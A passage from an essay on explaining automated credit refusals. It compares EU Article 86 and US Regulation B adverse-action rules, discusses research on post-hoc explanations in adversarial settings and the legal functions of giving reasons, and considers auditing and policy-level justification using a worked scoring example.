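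Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, took effect that July. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the law postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, with credit scoring under the earlier date. The delay may not cover Article 86, which is in a separate chapter from those duties. But the right depends on a system being classified as high-risk, so if the classification rules were also postponed, applicants may be unable to use it before December 2027.

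In the United States, the duty to explain a credit refusal is older and doesn't depend on whether a computer made the decision. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its Regulation B, a lender generally has 30 days after receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses credit, it must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that they can request them. Saying that the applicant's score was too low is not specific enough. These notices are meant to discourage discrimination and help people correct mistakes or improve their chances of getting credit.

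The official commentary on Regulation B requires the stated reasons to describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored. The lender must disclose such a factor even if the applicant can't see how it relates to creditworthiness, but doesn't have to explain how or why it counted against the applicant. A notice that cites "missed payment" could therefore comply without justifying the penalty of 0.5.

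The European rules require more detail about how the decision was made, but they too are mainly about causes. None of the three clearly requires the lender to argue for its policy in the explanation. Anti-discrimination law may make a particular ground for a decision unlawful, and an accurate account of the causes can help an applicant invoke that law.

### When the explainer has an interest in the answer

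A lender that has to explain a refusal is also the party the applicant may want to challenge. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) argues that this conflict of interest undermines most post-hoc explanations of individual decisions. It distinguishes cooperative settings, such as debugging, where everyone wants the most informative explanation, from adversarial ones, where the giver and the receiver want different things.

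The argument starts from the claim that a complicated model has no unique "true reason" for a decision. Many explanations fit the same output, and the party explaining the decision chooses among them. That party has no incentive to choose the explanation most useful for a complaint, and the person who receives it has no correct answer to compare it with. People need a true explanation to contest a decision or do better next time, so those who rely on the one they receive may not achieve either.

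The researchers illustrate the variety with standard datasets. For the same person and the same model, one attribution method assigned a large share of the influence to age, while another ranked capital gains as most influential. On a German credit dataset, an ordinary black-box model had more than 100 counterfactual explanations for each person. Two other models gave the same output for 94% of their predictions for diabetes patients, but even when the outputs matched, the explanations could be quite different.

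Under Regulation B, this can happen without any dishonesty. The regulation's commentary accepts two methods for choosing the principal reasons. The first compares the applicant's points for each factor with the average among people who only just passed, and the second uses the average among all applicants. The original refused applicant gets 1.2 points for income and −0.5 for the missed payment. Suppose people who just pass average 1.2 and −0.2, and all applicants average 1.8 and −0.25. By the first method, the applicant falls short only on missed payments. By the second, they fall short by 0.6 on income and 0.25 on missed payments, so income becomes the main reason.

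Bordt and colleagues establish that whoever gives an explanation has a great deal of discretion. Their experiments don't show how lenders use that discretion, and their conclusion that no true reason exists seems too strong for some questions. For example, rerunning an application with a clean record can settle whether a clean record would have brought approval. Much of the ambiguity comes from letting the lender choose the comparison, so applicants are in a stronger position if they can choose it, though they still need some way to verify the lender's reply.

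The two diabetes models also raise a problem about justifying decisions. If two models are about equally accurate and only one refuses a particular loan applicant, the lender can't justify the refusal merely by citing the accuracy of the model it chose.

### What reason-giving does in law

Wasserman Rozen and colleagues reach a similarly negative conclusion by asking why the law requires reasons. They identify four functions of giving reasons and argue that explanations of AI systems given to ordinary recipients fail at the first three.

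1. Reasons promote better and fairer decisions, because a person who must give reasons tends to decide more slowly and carefully. A model doesn't become more careful because software will later explain its output.
2. Reasons support due process by helping people to challenge a decision and a court to review it. Current methods mostly produce clues that an expert has to interpret, and the company that supplies them may be an opponent.
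3. Reasons acknowledge the human agency of the person who decides and of the person affected. In an automated decision, nobody is exercising judgement in the usual sense, and it is doubtful that a machine can acknowledge anyone's agency.
4. Reasons strengthen the decision-maker's authority by making decisions easier to accept. Explanations of AI can do this very well, which worries the researchers, because people may accept a decision on the strength of a fluent account that has little to do with how the system reached it.

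They add that research may be moving in this direction. A 2017 survey found growing interest in explanations that increase trust or persuade users, while work on transparency had levelled off or declined. That survey is now old, and the wider argument is a legal analysis rather than a study of how explanations affect the people who receive them.

The first point also leaves out the staff who build and approve the model. A manager who knows that the lender will have to write "we deducted points because of your religion" has a strong incentive to remove the deduction before anyone applies. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues mention possible effects on designers but expect them to be weak, which seems premature because the effect probably depends on whether the law requires the explanation to give the actual cause. The second point is stronger against technical charts than against a plain statement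 that lets someone notice that their income was recorded wrongly. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues admit that they offer no alternative.

### Other ways to justify a decision

A readable model is the most direct way to address the problem of competing explanations, because the applicant no longer depends on the comparison the lender chose. Bordt and colleagues expect much of their criticism not to apply to readable models, but they knew of no research that had tested such models where the parties have opposing interests. Reading the formula shows that a missed payment lowers the score by 0.5, but not whether it should.

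Bordt and colleagues point out that an outside examiner who checks the lender's explanations needs to be able to query the model, and could then ignore those explanations and test its decisions directly. For example, the examiner could resubmit the second lender's past applications with only the religion changed. Among people with no missed payments, the decision would change for everyone with an income from 25 up to 32.5. Such a test is itself a way to obtain an explanation, so this reply is an argument about who should query the model.

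Such a test finds only what the examiner looks for. If the lender penalised neighbourhoods where members of the religion tend to live, changing the religion on the form would not change the decision. The examiner would also have to compare outcomes between groups and then find out what caused any difference.

Giving the examiner the training data and test results would make this easier. But Bordt and colleagues warn that even with full access, many design choices would still be hard for an examiner to prove unreasonable, and that a thorough examination takes considerable staff and money.

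None of this replaces the reasons people had for the policy behind the model. Affected people sometimes ask for these reasons directly. *Information That Matters* (Schmude, Koesten and colleagues, 2024) reports 24 interviews in which participants who saw high risks in a system wanted to know the intentions behind its use.

Suppose the lender earns £300 on a loan that a borrower repays and loses £3,000 on a default. It breaks even when about 9.1% of borrowers default. If 12% of people with scores around 0.7 default, the lender loses an average of £96 per loan to them and has a commercial reason to refuse. If only 8% default, it gains an average of £36 per loan and, by its own standard, should approve them. The applicant, or someone acting for them, can ask for the default rate and dispute it. They can also dispute the standard, because a profitable rule may still be wrong. The deduction for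 religion, for example, would be wrong even if members of that religion defaulted more often.

An argument of this kind gives the lender's managers a position they have to defend, which no attribution or counterfactual can do. A good policy justifies only the decisions that follow it, so the managers would still have to show that the score of 0.7 came from the stated formula and an accurate record.
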